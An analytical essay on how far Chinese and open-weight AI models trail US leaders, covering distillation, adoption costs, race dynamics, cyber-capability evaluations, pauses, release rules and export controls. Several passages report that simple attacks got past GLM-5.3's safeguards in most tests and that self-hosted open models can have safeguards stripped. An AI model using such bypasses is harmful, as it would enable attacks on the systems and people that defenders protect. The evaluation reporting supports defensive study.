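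A better test of whether a trailing developer depends on the leaders is whether it slows down when they stop it from training on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. One person familiar with Z.ai's plans told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times. If so, Z.ai's pace depends to some extent on American models. But this is one anonymous account, and new US limits on computing power took effect the same month. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says that a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size.

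Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argued after Kimi K3's release that distillation from American models could have contributed only a little to it, and that its developer, Moonshot, succeeded by scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments. Kimi K3 also ranked first on a public leaderboard for web page design, ahead of every American model it might have copied. That result is hard to explain by imitation alone, but a developer can also take first place in a narrow area by training hard for it.

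Lambert argues that a stronger model's answers matter less for training than they used to, because developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. He also thinks Chinese developers share ideas with one another more openly than American ones do, which could make China the most likely place for a discovery that puts open models ahead. Epoch AI is more skeptical, because many of the most important advances so far, including reasoning models, came from companies with the most computing power.

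A forward-looking lag is more relevant to these arguments than a backward-looking one, but it has to be forecast. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released on 7 April 2026, would score 161 on the ECI, and that the Chinese trend would reach that level around 7 March 2027. That is a forward-looking lag of 11 months, compared with a backward-looking lag of about six months on the same trend lines. The forecast assumes that Chinese progress continues at its past pace, so it would be wrong if that pace depended on distillation and Chinese developers lost access to the model outputs they needed for it.

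### Cost and adoption

Another view is that the race depends less on who has the best model than on whose models people use. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong says use of open-weight models has surged because flagship models are "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer adds that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

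According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the Republican chairs of two US House committees found in a 20 November 2026 report that American startups and large companies are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

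For example, if a company needs a model that scores at least 140 on some index, the follower's lag no longer matters to that company once the follower reaches 140, and the company chooses based on the cost gap. A follower with a constant six-month lag can compete for all the work that the leader could do six months ago, and the amount of that work keeps growing. Lambert observes that many companies set up an open model once and never replace it, so early sales may also last. That fits the chairs' warning about how long removal would take.

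The main reason for doubt, which Lambert also gives, is that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable kinds of work possible. A follower could then handle most of the usage but earn little of the money. If its models process 60% of all tokens at a tenth of the leader's price, it receives only 13% of the spending.

OpenRouter's usage rankings need care because they leave out much of the leading developers' business. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to early October, at about 85 trillion tokens, according to China Daily. But Epoch AI notes that most people who use Claude probably don't do so through OpenRouter.

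Financial markets offer some indirect evidence that openness matters separately from capability. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines US bond yields around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. Long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. How far a model was from the frontier made no meaningful difference, so investors may have reacted more to who could use a model than to how advanced it was. However, the sample is small, and in some tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the existing trend.

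A company with routine work would choose the same cheap model whether that model was three or nine months behind the frontier, so none of this shows that Chinese models are catching up.

### How a lead affects caution

The size of a lead also matters for safety, because a developer with a close rival may feel unable to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, analyzes this problem with a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

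Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then avoids disaster with probability s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

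Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without being overtaken, so it sets its safety level s to its lead Δ divided by the enmity e, or takes full precautions if Δ is at least e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%.

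Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about capabilities, including their own. The table gives the model's results for two teams with an enmity of 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range shown.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
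| Neither team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In the wider range, a team that knows nothing about the teams' capabilities has little reason to cut precautions, because the difference in capability will usually decide the race anyway. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and stronger teams have to allow for that. When both capabilities are public, a leader with a narrow lead knows that it has to skip almost all precautions to stay ahead. Once a lead is large enough for the leader to take full precautions and still win, a larger lead adds no more safety, so the large leads don't make up for the narrow ones.

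Published estimates of lag provide this kind of information. In the model, a leader that believes its rival is two months behind will be less careful than one that believes the gap is eight months, even if the true lag is the same. Underestimating the lag could therefore do harm. But the model assumes a single winner and leaves out agreements between teams. Rivals who want to agree to slow down need to know how far along each of them is, so public information could also reduce the danger.

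The model's Δ is a difference between two teams at the same moment, so it is a kind of score gap. But one point of capability makes up for exactly one point of safety, and no benchmark uses such a unit. If precautions take time, the closest practical measure is the nearest rival's forward-looking lag. That lag should include unreleased models, whereas most published estimates are backward-looking and cover only public models.

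The nearest rival may also be in the same country. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These figures can understate a developer's lead, because the model that takes over may be the developer's own, but they fit Amodei's remark that the top US developers usually stay within a few months of one another. A six-week delay in training, like the one Anthropic announced in November, could use up much of a lead that short. An eight-month lead over China would give Anthropic more time for caution only if its American rivals slowed down too.

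## Which measure suits which decision

A hospital preparing for AI-assisted attacks, a company considering a pause, a developer about to publish a model's weights, and a government judging its export controls may consult estimates of lag. Each needs a different measure, often one that evaluators don't publish.

| Decision | What it requires | What published estimates usually give |
|---|---|---|
| How soon to strengthen defenses | Forward-looking lag in the dangerous skill, at a price attackers can afford | Backward-looking lag, often in general capability |
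| Whether to pause | The nearest rival's forward-looking lag, counting unreleased models | Lag between public models |
| Whether to release a model | How good the available models already are at the dangerous skill | Lag in months, or one overall score |
| Whether export controls work | The lag that would exist without them | The lag that exists with them |

### How much warning defenders get

Suppose a closed model reaches a new level of hacking skill in April, and a hospital's security team wants to know how long it has before anyone can download a model that good. The team needs a forward-looking lag, measured in cyber skills alone and ending on the day the open model's weights are released. The release date matters because a closed model's developer can monitor users, ban some of them or withdraw the model, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model once people have copies of it.

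Nobody can measure a forward-looking lag in advance, so defenders have to start from backward-looking ones. One of the most detailed comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. It concluded that recent open models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

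AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. AISI estimates that 18 of them call for a technical background but little cybersecurity experience, 25 for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for ten years or more. AISI also ran the models on simulated computer networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack on the network it describes in most detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

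| | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls outside it on the simulated network, because it did worse than a seven-month-old model that AISI doesn't count as part of the cyber frontier. The evidence that the lag has shrunk comes mainly from the short tasks, because on the simulated network even GLM-5.2's lag was within the range AISI measured in 2025.

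AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones because they had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alerts.

The more useful lag depends on the attacker. Skilled criminals may only need help with single steps, which a model that is good at short tasks can give, so the four-month lag fits them better. Someone without skills needs a model that can finish the whole attack, so defenders have somewhat more time.

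The number of people who could use a model this way also depends on its price. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Counting only shared successes tends to favor the weaker model, and AISI calculated these costs from the developers' list prices although it ran the open models elsewhere. But neither is likely to account for the 45-fold difference in the second pair.

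A low price lets an attacker run a model for longer, which can matter more than the lag. In a study by Lyptus Research, as The Decoder reports, open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months on 291 cyber tasks. The length of task that the best models could complete was also doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could manage tasks about half as long. But when the researchers raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's doubling time, that is worth

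5.7 × log₂(10.5/3.1) ≈ 10 months of progress

If open models benefit as much from a larger budget, an attacker who uses five times as many tokens could more than make up for having an older or weaker model. The cost can be modest. In a controlled test that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each.

A general lag can badly understate the lag in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, by scaling01's estimate. But UK AISI / CAISI tested it that month on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real software flaws, and it scored 32%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the benchmark's most severe outcome on any task, while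 the best models did so on an average of 20.

The joint test also has limits. Because of how Moonshot was hosting Kimi K3, the two institutes could run only some of their evaluations, and they estimated the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They also scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on that benchmark, while CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier. How an evaluator ran the test could therefore explain a gap of two or three points between models, but not a gap of 44 points.

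Average results can hide what matters most to a defender. On average, Kimi K3 got only about halfway through the attack on the simulated network, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven. An attacker can often try again, and with a 10% success rate the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

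(One success in ten is only a rough guide to the true rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.)

By October, GLM-5.3 had replaced Kimi K3 as the most notable open model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Barry's estimate that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and Claude Mythos Preview (165, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

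Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months and AISI's of four to seven use different end dates. Epoch AI counted to mid-October, and AISI counted to each model's release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would delay the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the weights came out on 28 August, GLM-5.3's lag at release was 4.7 months from Mythos Preview, or 5.8 months from GPT-5.4. Both figures are within AISI's range, so the two estimates don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

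In July, AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". That would mean a warning time of 4.7 months before open models caught up. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and the model still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index.

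AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's model with Mythos 5, Anthropic's best public model of June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Moonshot posted Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 6.9 months after Mythos Preview came out. If Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, defenders had between about five and seven months of warning. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July while the skills of freely available models have risen.

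Defenders can do more with those months if they have access to the closed model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group that included trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A hospital outside that group had the same warning time but could not use the model to check its own systems.

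A security team should probably plan for the short end of the range, about four months, because preparing too late is usually worse than preparing too early. If the team needs nine months to replace vulnerable equipment, none of these lags is long enough. It would have to start before any closed model reaches the dangerous level, so a forecast of the closed frontier would be more useful than an estimate of the lag.

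### Whether a leader can afford to pause

A leader considering a pause needs to know its nearest rival's forward-looking lag, counting unreleased models on both sides. If the rival needs six months to match the leader's current models and the leader stops for two, the leader keeps about four months of its lead, provided the rival doesn't change its pace.

Amodei's November figures give a rough idea of the leads Anthropic has in mind. Its six-week training delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers, but almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The case for a pause therefore depends partly on which rival the leader is worried about.

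Even a well-informed leader lacks some of the information it needs to measure its lead, because it knows how long it held back its own model but not how long its rival did. Suppose a leader is three months ahead on public models and held its own model back for two months. If the rival held nothing back, the true lead is five months. If the rival held its matching model back for four months, the true lead is only one month. A three-month pause would leave the leader two months ahead in the first case and two months behind in the second.

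Google's releases in autumn 2026 show how much a rival's public models can understate its position. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 on the ECI in early September. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and released it to the public on 13 October. It scored 166, three points below the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A competitor who judged Google by the September model would have been wrong by nine points within six weeks, which is almost eight months of progress at 14 points a year.

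Nine points may represent less time at the pace of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 in March, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is about two points a month, if updates to the ECI haven't shifted the scale much over that period. At that rate, nine points would be four and a half months, and Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead over OpenAI's best score in October would be two and a half months. A leader that converts its score gap at the older, slower rate would overestimate how long it can stop without losing its lead.

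The right measure also depends on what the leader pauses. If it stops training, rivals gain on its best model every day. If it stops only releases, its lead in capability can keep growing while its public models lose ground to rivals' and its sales suffer. The lag between public models is a reasonable guide to the sales lost in a release pause, but a poor guide to the capability lead lost in a training pause.

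### Whether a model is safe to release

A developer about to release a model may ask how much it would add to what people can already get. To find out, the developer needs to decide which existing models count as available, and compare their scores in a dangerous skill with the new model's on the day of release. A lag in months doesn't measure that difference in skill.

Moonshot made this kind of comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot published these results from its own test of how well models exploit real software flaws.

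| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten the best open model on Moonshot's test, but with them it scored lower. AISI, however, called it the first open-weight model to perform as well as Mythos 5 on its new simulated networks. Unless AISI left an equally good open model untested, Kimi K3.1 Pro outperformed all existing open models on AISI's test, though not on Moonshot's. The outcome of this kind of release rule therefore depends heavily on the choice of test, and a developer that picks its own test has an interest in the result.

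The rule also has to specify how much better than existing models a new one may be. Suppose several developers each promise not to exceed the best available model by more than three points. The first release can raise the best available score from 80 to 83, the second to 86 and the fifth to 95. Every developer has kept its promise, but freely available models are 15 points more dangerous. A fixed limit, such as a maximum score on an agreed test, doesn't rise with each release.

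Measurement error can raise the limit too. If ten open models are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. A developer can reduce this error by retesting the leading models before using any of their scores for comparison.

A closed developer might use the same reasoning to relax its safeguards. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, blocking their requests prevents less harm. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Claude's safeguards may therefore add little protection for tasks that GLM-5.3 can do. But the best closed models scored 11 points higher on Epoch AI's cyber index, and attackers can't get that extra ability from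 GLM-5.3.

A rule that refers to rivals' safeguards must specify how to test them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved developing exploits step by step. A developer that tested only openly malicious requests would have concluded that GLM-5.2 was fairly well protected. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however strong.

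The main objection to rules that depend on what rivals do is that the least careful developer can set the standard. If one company publishes a capable model with weak safeguards, every competitor with such a rule has a reason to weaken its own safeguards. The opposite rule, under which a developer takes on extra duties when it is ahead, avoids this problem but gives the developer a reason to understate its lead. In both cases, an outside evaluator should measure the lead, using a method fixed in advance.

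### Whether export controls work

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Some experts then put the American lead in AI at three years or more, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. By July 2026, after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba.)

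A critic of the controls could say that they failed, because China caught up while they were in force. A supporter could say that without them China would already be ahead. The observed lag can't settle the argument, because it combines two unknown quantities:

observed lag = lag without controls + effect of controls

An observed lag of six months could mean that China would otherwise trail by two months and that export controls added four. The controls could also have had no effect. They might even have shortened the lag from eight months, if a shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods.

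The fall from three years to a few months is also less informative than it looks, because some of it may come from a change in method. The first figure was an expert judgment, while later ones come from test scores, and the longest Chinese lag that Epoch AI measured with its index was 14 months, for GPT-4. Controls also take time to have an effect, since developers can keep using the chips they already own.

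The observed lag also reflects the controls as enforced, not as written. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 is weak evidence about what a fully enforced ban would do.

To estimate the missing quantity, an analyst has to work out how much computing power Chinese developers would have had without the controls, and then how much better their models would have been. There is some data on what each country has actually received. Bogaart and colleagues put the US share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at 72%, and China's at about 10%. They also found that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If both countries' additions have grown at that pace, the sevenfold difference is equivalent to

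ln(7.2) / ln(2.5) ≈ 2.2 years of growth

China is about 26 months behind in computing power by this rough measure, but most estimates put its best models less than a year behind. This is probably partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and rent computing power abroad. Companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers, which doesn't directly improve their best model.

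A hypothetical case illustrates the rest of the calculation. Suppose that without the controls, China would have received three times as much computing power and the United States the same amount as now. The ratio would fall from 7.2 to 2.4, and China's lag in computing power from 26 months to about 11. If the lag in capability shrank in the same proportion, an observed lag of six months would have been 2.7 months without the controls, so the controls would have added 3.3 months.

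Both assumptions could easily be wrong. Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than that, or used most of them to serve customers, in which case the effect on their best models would be close to zero. But if a developer has few chips, extra computing power might help it more than the proportional rule implies, because each experiment it can't run may delay a discovery. An analyst should therefore report a range of effects under several assumptions.

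Another approach is to compare Chinese developers with similar ones that the controls don't affect. American developers of open-weight models can buy advanced chips freely, yet by Raschka's count their best model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost twice as far behind the closed frontier as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Access to chips therefore isn't the only thing that determines a developer's lag. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of the controls, because Amazon and Moonshot differ in many other ways, including how much each depends on having a leading open model.

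Changes in the controls may provide better evidence. If the United States tightens them on a known date, analysts can check whether Chinese developers slow down afterwards relative to developers elsewhere. They can use this method to test Moonshot's warning that its major releases could come half as often without computing power abroad, though Moonshot has an interest in keeping that access. New safeguards against distillation could also slow Chinese developers at the same time.

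The lag between the best models may not be the right outcome to study. A shortage of chips can leave a developer with enough computing power to train an excellent model but too little to serve it to many customers. Export controls would then limit how widely Chinese companies could offer AI services, even though the lag stayed the same. A government that wants to limit those services should look at how much work Chinese companies' data centers can do, and at what price.

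## How claims about lag are slanted, and how to check one

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to crypto.news' *DeepSeek says its new V4 models trail OpenAI and Google*. A week later CAISI put the lag at about eight months and contrasted this with two months, a figure it had inferred from DeepSeek's test results. The two organizations' own estimates differed by two to five months, but anyone who read only CAISI's summary would have thought they differed by six.

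CAISI described the test results accurately and may not have known about DeepSeek's estimate. But the contrast made the dispute look larger than it was, and readers could see this only by checking what DeepSeek had said.

### Who gains from a large or a small gap

| | A small reported gap helps them | A large reported gap helps them |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | argue for export controls, or against rules that would slow them down | attract customers and investors, or justify a pause |
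| Challengers | attract customers and investors | ask for chips or state support |
| US officials | argue for tighter controls | show that existing controls work |
| Chinese officials | show that US controls have failed | argue for more spending on domestic chips |
| Campaigners on AI rules | argue that the US can't afford to slow down | argue that it has time to be careful |

Anthropic has had reasons to make the gap look small and reasons to make it look large. When it argued for tighter export controls, it said that unauthorized distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap rapidly. In November, when it delayed training its next model, Amodei wrote that the leading US developers seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. A lead of that size is enough to absorb a six-week delay, but it also gives Anthropic a reason not to stop for much longer.

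Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". Nvidia wanted to sell more advanced chips in China, which is easier to argue for if export controls haven't held Chinese developers back.

In the October article that reported a 3% gap, China Daily quoted Tang Jie as saying that China still needs to catch up in high-end chips and fundamental AI architecture. It introduced Tang only as a Tsinghua University professor, but Tang is also a founder and the chief scientist of Z.ai, which would benefit from better chips.

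Investors gain or lose depending on which companies they own. Kimi K3's launch set off a sharp market reaction, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. But a small gap in capability is weak evidence about profits. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3% figure, warned that China's AI industry might not be profitable until 2030, because more than 1,100 language models compete for low-margin business. His warning appears in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

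Governments and companies sometimes benefit from publishing nothing. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* points out that neither government and none of the companies has an incentive to disclose its progress or constraints. As a result, outsiders often can't tell how the two countries compare until an event such as the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1 reveals it.

### Manipulation, emphasis and disagreement

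A motive to mislead doesn't prove that anyone manipulated a result. A critic needs evidence that someone knowingly published a false result or tested something other than the product named. One of the closest public cases involves Meta, which in April 2025 promoted Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating that belonged to a version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Even this case isn't clear-cut, since Meta had labeled the tested version "experimental", though Arena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer.

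Selective emphasis is much more common and usually involves no false statement. The Phoenix article, from the Chinese outlet Guancha, calls distillation accusations against Chinese developers groundless. The word appears in the middle of a summary of Lea's warnings, so readers can't tell whether it is Lea's opinion or the reporter's.

Evaluators can disagree honestly even when they all report everything. CAISI and DeepSeek got the same result on GPQA Diamond. They differed over which other tests to run, and a reasonable person could defend either list.

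### Ways to change the gap without changing the models

A writer can make a follower look closer by comparing it with something other than the leader's best model. In September, Franzen (2026) covered the launch of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, under a headline that placed the model's benchmark results above those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 about a week earlier, so a win over Opus 5 didn't show that DeepSeek had caught up with Anthropic. The headline also went further than the article's summary, which said that early outside tests pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in intelligence.

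The choice of starting date can exaggerate a trend. Reports of Bloomberg Intelligence's October figure of 3% compared it with a gap of 15% earlier in the year. In July, the firm had said that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The drop to 3% is 12 points from 15%, but only seven from 10%. The 15% may well be correct for its month, but a reader who sees only that month gets the most dramatic version of the trend.

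A writer can make the same gap on a saturated test look trivial by quoting scores or alarming by quoting error rates. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA Diamond and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%. DeepSeek scored about 6% lower but gave two and a half times as many wrong answers (10% against 4%).

An index can also change between two reports while keeping its name. In September, Vals AI (2026), an evaluation company, gave V4.1 Flash 57.86% on its Vals Index and ranked it first among open-weight models. By 6 October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* listed the same model at 51.32%, behind Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 had dropped from just over 57% to 50.3%. Both models are unlikely to have got worse within a month, so the company had probably changed the tests. Such changes are routine. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the nine tests in the firm's current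 index and lists another 14 as "legacy evaluations".

A developer can test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before it released Llama 4. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. That is about half of the 39-point US lead that Stanford reported for March 2026. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's advantage is genuine, and collecting new votes on the winner would remove most of the luck. Arena rejected the charge of unfairness and said that any developer could submit several variants. That is a fair reply about the rules, but a developer that submits more variants still gets more chances at a lucky score.

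A model's release date affects which rival it is compared with. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro the next day. If DeepSeek had released its model two days earlier, the first reports would have compared it with GPT-5.4, which DeepSeek's own results matched. There is no evidence that either company picked its date for this reason, but a developer that knew a rival's schedule could.

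Estimates can also differ widely when nobody is trying to slant them. SPAR compared the best US and Chinese models on three measures in March 2026 and found gaps from 1.4% to 6.8%, nearly a fivefold range. Two journalists acting in good faith could write opposite stories by choosing different figures. SPAR concludes that the evidence doesn't support confident claims in either direction, and that export controls based on a specific figure risk unintended consequences.

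The data are also sparse. SPAR tracked 447 models and 291 benchmarks, or about 130,000 possible model-benchmark pairs, but had comparable developer and independent scores for only 194 of them.

### Remedies and their limits

An evaluator who fixes the tests before seeing any results can't drop those with inconvenient results. CAISI says it did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it announced the commitment in the same document as the results, so outsiders can't check which came first. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) registered the plan for *Frontier Lag*, their study of academic AI evaluations, on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, so readers can compare the plan with the finished paper. AI evaluators could do the same without revealing any test questions. The drawback of a fixed plan is that the chosen tests eventually become saturated.

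Task-level results would let readers apply their own weights and look for errors, but publishing the tasks gives developers something to train on. To limit this, the creators of LiveBench, a benchmark with automatically checked answers, replace all the questions every six months and hold back the newest ones for a while, according to the documentation of *LiveBench* in a UK government collection of tests. But scores from different question sets aren't directly comparable, and Epoch AI describes like-for-like comparisons as possible within each release. Evaluators with private tests can instead publish a table showing which numbered tasks each model solved, without the tasks themselves. Outsiders could then rerun the statistics, though they still couldn't judge whether the questions were any good.

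Publishing several measures together makes it harder to mislead readers with a favorable one. SPAR published three, and the range it found is more informative than any single figure. But a headline still has room for only one number. Indexes that share benchmarks can also be wrong in the same direction.

Uncertainty ranges help readers judge small differences between scores. In September, Vals AI reported a margin of 1.16 points on V4.1 Flash's score. The model led Kimi K3 by less than a point, so the data couldn't reliably show which model was better. But such margins usually cover only chance variation on the tests the evaluator ran. V4.1 Flash's score had dropped 6.5 points by October, more than five times the stated margin.

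Evaluators with no stake in the results are hard to find. CAISI belongs to a government that sets export controls, which The Decoder raised as a reason for doubt. Private evaluators have interests too. Abacus.AI, the AI company that introduced LiveBench, says on its *Research* page that it focuses on fine-tuning open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in customers thinking well of them. Nothing suggests that this has affected LiveBench's scores, which come from questions with objectively correct answers.

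Few sources are neutral, so it helps to look for statements that go against the speaker's interest, which are more persuasive than claims about the speaker's own strengths. DeepSeek had an incentive to claim parity when it launched V4 Pro, but it said it was three to six months behind. CAISI could have emphasized only DeepSeek's weaknesses, but it also called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and found it cheaper than its US counterpart on most benchmarks.

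### The case for and against CAISI's private tests

CAISI describes two of its nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro as held out and uncontaminated. One is PortBench, which CAISI built. The other is a part of ARC-AGI-2 that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish, although a few outside organizations may have seen its tasks.

The argument for private tests is that a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. DeepSeek matched the US leaders on the tests it reported and fell far behind on these two, as one would expect if its public test scores are inflated. A critic can reply that the results could be explained equally well if the private tests are harder, contain mistakes, or use a format that suits American models. Nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench to check for these problems.

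CAISI's published scores show how much depends on this. If its five subjects count equally, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 20 points on average. ARC-AGI-2 contributes 6.6 of those points (a fifth of a 33-point gap) and PortBench contributes 3.4 (a tenth of a 34-point gap), so half of the total comes from tests that outsiders can't check. Without the two tests, the average over the four remaining subjects is

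(39 + 7 + 5.5 + 2) / 4 ≈ 13 points

The gap is smaller but doesn't disappear, mainly because of the 39 points in cyber skills. CAISI built the cyber benchmark too, from hacking challenges on a platform that Arizona State University developed.

CAISI successfully repeated DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond test, but that doesn't show that PortBench is a fair test. CAISI could show this by letting another institute inspect PortBench's tasks in confidence, or by publishing old tasks once it has replaced them. In May 2026 it said it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would answer some of the criticism but wouldn't let outsiders check the tasks themselves.

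### Auditing "around 3 percent, the lowest on record"

On 9 October 2026, China Daily reported that China's top models had narrowed the performance gap with their US rivals to "around 3 percent, the lowest on record". It credited Bloomberg Intelligence but didn't say which test the figure came from.

An earlier Phoenix story, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), fills in most of what is missing. The scores are from LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's best model had 83.4. The story doesn't name the Anthropic model. The percentage is the difference divided by the higher score:

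(83.4 − 81.1) / 83.4 ≈ 2.8%

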